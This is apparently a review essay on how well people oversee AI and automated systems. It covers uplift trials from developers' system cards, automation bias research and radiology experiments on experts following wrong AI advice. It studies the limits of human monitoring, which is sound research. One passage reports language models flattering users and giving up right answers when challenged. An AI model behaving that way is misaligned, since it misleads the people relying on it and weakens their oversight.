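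Training doesn't guarantee that people will use what they learn. The four-hour course covered tools for working with images, but 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded an image. Short courses have had mixed results elsewhere, including among the BCG consultants. Participants may need to learn when to trust a model as much as how to prompt it. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, many interviewees said people in trials use AI less than the researchers expect, but some said people can also use it too much.

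None of the three trials can settle the dispute, because none assigned training at random. A trial could settle it by randomly assigning people to three groups: no model, a model without training, and a model with training. The difference between the last two groups would show how much of the shortfall training removes. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying participants' training in this way. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials. The interviewees described recurring difficulties, including uneven AI literacy, models that change during a study, and users who keep getting better at using them.

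### Trials in developers' 2026 system cards

Developers' newer trials mostly use people with scientific training. For the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence to write a complete laboratory protocol in 16 hours. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures and did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Five protocols that the model wrote alone as an agent averaged 4.0.

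The biologists therefore did no measurably better than the model alone, but they didn't do much worse either, unlike many of Zhang and colleagues' novices. The groups were too small to support further conclusions. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, while an earlier group using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. But the earlier group could spread the 16 hours over four days instead of three, and chance could also explain much of the difference.

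In later exercises, each biologist worked with an expert in using language models. For its June 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked six such pairs to design a way of protecting crops from an imaginary disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

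That conclusion goes further than the design allows. No team worked without the model, so the exercise didn't measure how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it. And even if specialist knowledge made no difference, generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for its September card on Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell whose work was whose. Together the two exercises suggest that any remaining advantage for specialists on this task was small. They don't show how much the model, the AI experts or the task contributed to keeping it small.

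The same cards also contain signs that domain expertise still matters. In the June chemistry tests, Anthropic found that the model gave more help to users who had more scientific expertise or put more work into elicitation. In September, specialists on the crop task noticed that several resistance genes conflicted with one another, which the model had not flagged. Members of Anthropic's scientific staff who tested Mythos 5.1 said they had needed their subject knowledge to ask useful questions.

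Users' impressions are a poor guide to how much they gained. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where they knew least. One pointed out that people are also worst at spotting a model's errors in those areas, so the help may look better than it is.

These exercises paired a microbiologist who has a PhD with an expert in language models. They may describe a capable small group quite well, but they don't replace trials with novices like Hong and colleagues', which tested models that are now more than a year old. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while that trial was running, and that developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. It advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed.

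## Why people miss the errors of automated systems

In the biology trials, novices often didn't know enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one. But people also miss errors that they would easily have caught without the system. Psychologists and engineers were studying this decades before chatbots existed, mostly in pilots and industrial plant operators, who often had instruments in front of them showing that something was wrong.

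### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley introduced four terms that researchers still use. "Use" means choosing to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" means relying on it too much, and "disuse" means neglecting or underusing it. "Abuse" means that designers or managers automate a function without considering how this will affect people's performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do.

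The 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for about 24 hours. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions a case of persistent disuse at an automated plant, where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

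False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and often arise because designers forget how rare the fault is. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal checks. In 100,000 checks, it sounds for 99 of the 100 faults and 999 times when nothing is wrong, so about one alarm in 11 is real. An operator therefore has good reason to start ignoring the alarm, but will then miss some real faults. A less sensitive alarm would cause less disuse, but people who assumed that no alarm meant no fault would miss more faults.

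People can miss an automated system's errors even when they use it sensibly. Alberdi (2009) warns that terms like "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and lead to remedies that don't work. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through takes ten hours to fix. Checking then saves an average of 480 minutes per error, so it saves time overall only if more than about 1% of outputs are wrong. Someone who skips the check when the error rate is 0.2% will occasionally miss an error without having been complacent.

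### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking too little, while automation bias means treating an automated cue as a substitute for evidence. For example, a busy pharmacist might use software that flags dangerous drug combinations. A complacent pharmacist stops reading the prescriptions the software has passed. One with automation bias might refuse a harmless prescription because the software flagged it, without looking up the drugs.

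*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed either high or low for some people, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

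After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed malfunctions very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

People could therefore recognise a malfunction when they looked for one, but they had other things to do, and attention tends to go to tasks that seem to need it. Steering goes visibly wrong within seconds if a pilot neglects it, while an automated monitor can look fine for a long time without being checked. Perhaps the periods of low reliability reminded people to keep looking.

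The result also fits the idea that trust follows recent experience. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) cites Lee and See's 2004 work on trust, which found that people can rely too much on automation when they misjudge its competence or stop actively checking it. Experience is a poor guide to rare errors. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and its errors are independent, the first 50 answers will all be right for more than a third of users (0.98^50 = 0.36). Errors that users don't notice make this worse, because users take them for successes.

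#### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They steered with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the other instruments were always right.

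The table gives the average number of correct responses, calculated from Skitka's error counts. Students without the aid are assumed to have made no commission errors, since they had no instructions to follow.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
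| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

(Skitka's discussion says that students with the aid responded to 65% of the unannounced events, but the average implies 59%, and only 59% is consistent with the total.)

The aid clearly helped overall, since it added about 11 correct responses and prevented only about 6. But a student who always followed it would have got 88 events right, so the students added almost nothing to the aid's own accuracy. If they had kept its benefits and stayed as alert as the unaided students on the other 12 events, they would have got about 95 right.

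The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Yet they followed an average of nearly four of its six wrong instructions. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid had let them hand off responsibility for the gauges and the map. This suggests that telling people a system is unreliable may not be enough to make them check it.

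Students working for course credit had little reason to care about a missed gauge, so professionals might not make the same errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Some pilots shut down an engine because they wrongly believed it was on fire.

Shutting down an engine on doubtful evidence is not necessarily a mistake, since ignoring a real fire could be much worse. The pilots' false memories are stronger evidence of bias. Mosier recounts in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009) that pilots justified the shutdown by recalling several confirming indicators that had not been present. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and thinks experience may contribute to it, because experienced pilots know what to expect in a fire.

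Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. They did find that pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But they made this comparison after seeing the results, and the difference may exist only because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

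#### Practice, training and a second person

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and novices. This doesn't mean that they affect both equally. The two researchers also concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. They argued that the two problems overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

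Skitka's second experiment suggests that the conclusion about training is slightly too strong. In it, 144 students used the same simulator and aid, either alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

Students who had learned about the errors made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those told that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must check. Neither the prompt nor a second person made a difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

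Omission errors may be harder to prevent through training because nothing prompts the person to check. When the aid gives an instruction, a student who has learned to distrust it can check the gauge. But to catch an event the aid has missed, the student has to watch the gauges constantly, which is the job the aid was meant to take over.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Operators are also supposed to take over when automation fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes this harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining work therefore includes the hardest part of the job, and the operator gets less practice at it than before.

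When a chemical plant that has run automatically for months develops a fault, the operator has to stabilise it by hand. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one. Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which is harder to recall if the operator rarely uses it. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an emergency doesn't have that time. Because the fault is probably unusual, the operator also needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

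Watching for faults is also difficult. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An automatic alarm can monitor for faults instead, but somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

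Bainbridge writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator can't check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may require the most investment in training operators, because the operators rarely have to intervene. Bainbridge based this argument on earlier research and did not test it as a whole. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later examined three fields that depend on technology and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

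Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly where someone must take over quickly. If a chatbot fails while drafting a letter, the user can stop and think, or write the letter the next day. A pilot has much less time when an automated system fails in flight.

### What carries over to language models

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for people to make an AI system safer. They can take over when it fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the combination performs better than either alone. Bainbridge was mainly concerned with taking over, while Skitka's experiments are about detecting errors, which is what most users of language models have to do.

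Some of the older findings apply to chatbots better than others. Chatbot users rarely spend long periods waiting for something to go wrong, since they ask for each answer and read it when it arrives. Such waiting is more of a problem for someone who watches an automated process all day. Complacency caused by competing tasks probably applies well to chatbots, because people often use them in the middle of other work. In the 1993 experiment, people who had nothing else to do caught the failures easily, but those failures were visible to anyone who looked, whereas a person who reads a chatbot's answer with full attention may still not see what is wrong with it.

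An error can look normal, as it did before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Mosier recounts that the pilots probably wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had left the aircraft in a mode in which the same setting meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The automation followed the crew's setting, and the display looked much the same in both modes. Similarly, a chatbot that has misunderstood a request can give a fluent and accurate answer to the wrong question.

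#### Fluency and citations

Unlike a warning light, a language model's answer comes with an explanation, and often with references, which can make people believe it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. It is a position paper and describes these studies only briefly, so it gives little idea of how large the effects are. But the mechanism is plausible, and graders of the BCG consultants' work similarly found AI-aided recommendations more coherent even when they were wrong.

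Judging people's knowledge by whether they explain a subject clearly and cite the right papers works reasonably well, because learning to do both takes years of study. But a language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong. Its citations are weak evidence until the user opens them and checks that they support the claim.

#### Errors with no fixed signature

The students in Skitka's study could check every instruction against a gauge they knew was accurate. Users of language models rarely have such an easy check because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, long text or code often has no single correct answer to compare it with. Checking it therefore takes time and domain expertise, and users are most tempted to skip the check when it takes more effort.

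An AI model's errors also vary from one answer to the next. An operator can learn that a particular sensor sticks in cold weather, but a model that gets one calculation right may get a similar one wrong. Gaube and colleagues note that an AI system's effectiveness can change over time. Experience with a model is still useful, but it goes out of date faster than experience with a sensor.

#### Asking the model to defend its answer

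Unlike the pilots in these experiments, users of language models can question the system. They can ask for the source of a claim, the steps of a calculation or the best argument against a recommendation. This helps most when the reply contains something the user can check elsewhere, such as a page number or a test that anyone can run.

Questioning a model helps much less when it replies with another assertion. A pilot who doubts one instrument checks another that works independently, but a second answer from the same model may repeat the mistake. The model may also back down when it was right. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models that tend to flatter users endorsed what users said more often than human judges did, and users trusted these models more. If a model asked "Are you sure?" would back down from right and wrong answers equally often, the user can't learn from its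 backing down whether the first answer was right. A question that doesn't reveal which answer the user prefers is probably safer.

### Remedies and what they cost

One popular remedy is to make people answer before they see the AI's answer. This is meant to reduce anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

The dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues gave their own answer before seeing the assistant's, and they still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the assistant was wrong. No group saw the assistant's answer first, so the study can't show whether answering first reduced over-reliance. The risk of answering first is that people may become anchored to their own mistakes, as these physicians often did.

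Answering first also takes effort, and people dislike it. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The extra work can also make results worse. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance fell with a computer's help because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Answering first also doesn't help people who can't produce an answer of their own.

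Checking every output may not be practical. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the system was likely to grade badly.

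Concentrating on likely errors makes sense only if the overseer knows where errors are likely. Some participants also liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is unlikely to be the best way to find mistakes. The workshops collected opinions and did not compare how many errors each approach caught. The tight time limit may explain much of the frustration, but time pressure is a realistic problem. Mosier reports that pilots under time pressure searched less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses.

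Reminders are easy to add but may have almost no effect. The word "Verify" did not help Skitka's students, and chatbot notices that advise users to check important information are very similar. Reminders may even do harm if an organisation uses them instead of giving people the time and means to check. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

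Designers could instead change how the system works. Bainbridge suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. For a language model, this might mean working in short steps and stopping after each one, which would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save. Deliberately adding errors to keep people alert is riskier. Bainbridge thought that operators would stop trusting the system, and so rely on it too little instead of too much.

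Warnings could also depend on the reader. Yang and Ma propose giving the model a profile of the user's strong, mixed and weak subjects, so that it explains its uncertainty more when the user is less able to judge the answer. In a pilot test using exam questions, models given the profile of a language-technology specialist added warnings to 1 of 30 answers about computing and to all 30 about medicine and law. Given the profile of a literature professor, the models added warnings to all 30 answers about computing but to only 22 of the 30 about medicine and law, although a literature professor is presumably no better at judging medical answers. No people took part, so the test doesn't show whether the warnings help anyone catch an error.

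Such warnings leave experts with the least protection in their own field, where they can also make mistakes. A warning on every medical answer doesn't identify the wrong ones, so users may learn to ignore it, as operators do with frequent false alarms. A better warning would also depend on how likely each answer is to be wrong. Its designers would then have to balance false alarms against missed errors, as with any alarm.

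## Whether experts catch AI errors that novices miss

In most experiments that compare experts with novices, the experts follow an AI system's wrong advice less often. They may be better at telling wrong advice from right, or they may just be less willing to take advice, in which case they would also reject more correct advice.

### Better judgement or less trust

In the simplified model of joint accuracy, a user accepts right answers at rate s and wrong answers at rate f, and gets the right answer with probability r after rejecting the AI's. Take three experts who all have an r of 0.80 and work with an AI that is right 90% of the time (a = 0.90):

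| Expert | s | f | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.907 |
| Discriminating | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.939 |
| Reluctant | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.867 |

The discriminating expert rejects more wrong answers than the trusting one and scores about 3 points higher. The reluctant expert rejects just as many wrong answers, but also rejects 45% of the right ones and fails to replace a fifth of those, ending up 4 points below the trusting expert. Even much milder reluctance would cancel the benefit of catching errors, since the 3-point gain would disappear if the discriminating expert accepted 77% of right answers instead of 95%.

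In general, if a user lowers both acceptance rates by the same amount d, joint accuracy changes by

d[(1 − a)r − a(1 − r)] = d(r − a)

The first term in the brackets covers the AI errors that the user now corrects, and the second covers the right answers that the user now replaces with wrong ones. General reluctance therefore helps only if r is greater than a or, roughly, if the expert is more accurate than the AI. Fewer experts will meet that condition as AI systems improve.

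In an experiment that gave people only wrong advice, experts who can tell right advice from wrong would score the same as experts who are reluctant to take any advice. Researchers have to include right advice as well to tell the two groups apart.

### Experiments that planted wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The 11 radiologists in the least experienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

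| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 72% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists did better than the system, by about one percentage point. The final column shows the system accuracy above which accepting every suggestion would be the better policy, if the radiologists' habits stayed the same.

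The very experienced radiologists beat the inexperienced ones by more than 9 points overall, almost entirely because they caught more of the system's 12 wrong suggestions. Their lead would shrink to about 4 points if the system were right 95% of the time, because there would be fewer errors to catch.

The most experienced radiologists also did slightly better when the system's suggestion was correct, so there is no sign here that experience made them override correct suggestions. But everyone saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so it is hard to tell how much of the experts' advantage came from resisting wrong suggestions and how much from being better at reading mammograms. Some resistance seems likely, because when the system suggested too high a rating, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced. *Augmentation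 or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

The results of a larger experiment on chest X-rays were less favorable to expertise. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, with right advice on six and wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from a radiologist.

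When the advice was wrong, the radiologists were right in about 50% of cases and the other physicians in about 38%. Among the radiologists, 28.3% got both of these cases right and 27.5% got both wrong, compared with 17.3% and 41.7% of the other physicians.

The radiologists did 40.1% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 37.5% better. If these are percentage points, as the other results suggest, wrong advice hurt the radiologists at least as much as it hurt the other physicians, although the radiologists were more accurate with both kinds of advice. Over all eight cases, the radiologists would have averaged about 80% and the other physicians about 66%, while someone who followed all the advice would have scored 75%.

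Yet the radiologists had noticed that something was wrong. They rated the quality of the wrong advice one point lower than the right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Both groups also felt less confident when their diagnosis was wrong. Many radiologists therefore doubted the advice but still didn't reach the right diagnosis, perhaps because they had no better answer.

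#### Experts' confidence

An expert's doubts are useful only if the expert is more likely to be wrong when in doubt. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and their colleagues found some evidence that this is the case in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). In their study, 302 people, mostly dermatologists and dermatology trainees, diagnosed images of skin lesions, first alone and then with help from an image-recognition system. The most useful kind of help showed the probability of each of seven diagnoses, and it raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%.

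The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the system's probabilities, and the experts changed 14.7%. The experts were selective about it. When the system disagreed with them, they switched 53.9% of the time if they had been unsure and 29.8% of the time if they had been confident. They gained 13.4 points from the system on cases where they were unsure and nothing on cases where they were confident, because they were usually right about those already. The least experienced participants tended to give way even when they were confident. (The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, so a quick guess would count as a confident diagnosis.)

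This is a kind of discrimination, but it depends on experts knowing the limits of their own knowledge and doesn't require them to spot anything wrong with the AI's answer. It was not enough when the researchers altered the probabilities for some images so that the system favoured a random wrong diagnosis. The system's median effect went from a gain of 9.5 points to a loss of 6.3 points, and participants at every level of experience did worse than they had alone. Only 14 of the 155 people in that comparison had more than ten years' experience, too few to measure precisely how much less the experts lost.

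#### Complete resistance in two small studies

In two smaller radiology studies, the most experienced participants were not misled. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced doctors considered unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced doctors, it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, probably from three doctors, so one expert who was unusually unwilling to follow the AI could have affected the result considerably.

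The other study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave trainee radiologists a language model's estimates of breast-cancer risk, some of them misleading. On malignant cases, misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees. Advanced trainees, who had completed a placement in breast imaging, chose the right next step for the patient 88% of the time with good estimates and 96% with misleading ones, a difference that chance could explain.

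Even with good estimates, the early-stage trainees gave malignant cases the right BI-RADS rating only 44% of the time. Part of their difficulty was therefore a lack of skill that good advice didn't make up for, rather than misplaced trust.

The advanced trainees were not senior specialists, so modest training in the relevant task may protect people a lot. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that medical students deferred to wrong suggestions more than physicians did. But Chanda and colleagues' study of dermatology physicians showed that expertise doesn't fully protect people from being misled by language models. Fluent, confident text might mislead experts more than a rating or probability alone would, but none of the studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* tested this directly.

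The AI systems in the older experiments are out of date, and in two cases the "AI" was not a computer system. These limitations matter more for estimating how often people will receive wrong advice than for understanding how they react to it. A better system makes fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot than the random wrong diagnoses that Tschandl and colleagues used.

### Experts who reject good advice

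Trained military operators have made serious mistakes both by relying too much on automated systems and by rejecting them when they were right. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that the operators' organisation routinely defaulted to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

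Professional forecasters can also be reluctant to take advice. When 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 online workers answered the same estimation and forecasting questions, the professionals moved their answers less towards the advice they received, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'.

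That comparison of accuracy is based on three events, one of which was outside the professionals' field (whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016). The advice was also poor on average. It gave a 12% chance of new sanctions over a cyberattack, and they were imposed days before the deadline. Under the researchers' scoring rule, answering 50% to all three questions would have scored better than the advice. It is fairly clear that the professionals were reluctant to use the advice, but less clear how much this reduced their accuracy.

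Experts may have good reasons for being reluctant to follow AI advice. A senior radiologist involved in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older computer-aided detection systems. Distrusting those systems may have been sensible, but it could make radiologists reject good advice from a better system.

Reluctance was less visible in the chest X-ray experiments. In 2021, the radiologists gave lower ratings to advice they thought came from an AI, but they followed it just as much as advice from a colleague. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found no such difference in radiologists' ratings, and radiologists who thought the advice came from an AI were more confident in their diagnoses. All the advice in this second experiment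 was correct, so it did not test whether radiologists catch errors. Marking the relevant area on the X-ray raised the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.7 points. The radiologists' gain of 3.4 points could have been due to chance.

#### Years of experience as a predictor

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues had 140 radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. Some radiologists improved with the AI and others got worse. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI tools before predicted who would improve. One possible explanation is that experts reject more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the two effects cancel out.

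Yu and colleagues did not report whether experienced radiologists rejected more of both the AI's good and bad estimates, so this explanation is a guess. Another possible explanation is that experience matters mostly at the start of a career. Yu and colleagues split radiologists into two groups at six years' experience, whereas the beginners in the mammogram study had five months.

The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 100, the radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their error rose by 16.8 points. Their training on the system had included examples of its predictions, but they still could not consistently recognise its worst mistakes.

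Yu and colleagues also found that weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI than stronger ones. Measuring skill and benefit on the same cases would have made weaker radiologists appear to gain more, because people who do badly by chance tend to improve anyway. Yu and colleagues used different cases for each measurement, and the apparent advantage largely disappeared.

### Whether knowing about AI helps

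The experience in these studies was mostly in medicine. People who know more about AI might be better at judging when to trust it, whatever the subject.

Horowitz and Kahn tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about programming, use of AI applications and how much the person had heard about AI.

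People with the least background in AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The result does not show that people with the most background in AI used the advice best. The measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it can't distinguish good judgement from reluctance to change an answer. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

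Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier questions with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the survey group 9.0%. Those rates cover both right and wrong advice. For wrong advice alone, which was about half of the total, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

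They also report that both groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of all these questions. If so, the cadets were more discriminating and no more reluctant to take advice. But the figures are almost useless as a measure of reluctance. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, so the figures seem to include many people who had the right answer from the start. Only about half the advice was right, so the figures would otherwise mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten right suggestions.

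The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. They had military training and some teaching about AI, and they got 77% of practice rounds correct, compared with 52% for the public and 50% expected from guessing. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public, when chatbots were already familiar. Neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice after the analysis controlled for group.

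The cadets did pay more attention than the public to how well tested the source of the advice was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the source had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases. Asking how well a system has been tested is sensible, but it did not help in this experiment because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

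### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and medicine. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, override or stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

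Military policy is based on a similar assumption. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training personnel to understand the systems they use and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

The experiments support requiring competence in the subject, since people with more of it usually made better final decisions when the advice was wrong. But they don't support relying on that competence to catch errors, because the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. "Competence" could also mean skill with AI, but the evidence for requiring that is much weaker.

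Making users aware of automation bias seems less promising. Teaching the students in Skitka's study about it reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training, but the training was not randomly assigned. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air defence systems, and conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. They recommend changes to design and organisational processes as well as training.

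#### Green's criticism

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected by rules that require a person to check a government algorithm. Green added that such rules can make things worse, because an agency can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when it fails. Green proposed requiring agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

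In both the mammogram and the chest X-ray studies, the less expert group did worse than they would have by accepting all the advice. An organisation that appointed them as overseers would have added a formal safeguard but made its decisions less accurate.

One reply is that imperfect oversight can still be worth having. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study missed about half of the errors but still seem to have improved on the advice. Oversight also has purposes besides accuracy, such as giving someone who has been refused a loan a person to appeal to. The Act also sets requirements for the accuracy and testing of the systems themselves, so it does not rely on overseers alone.

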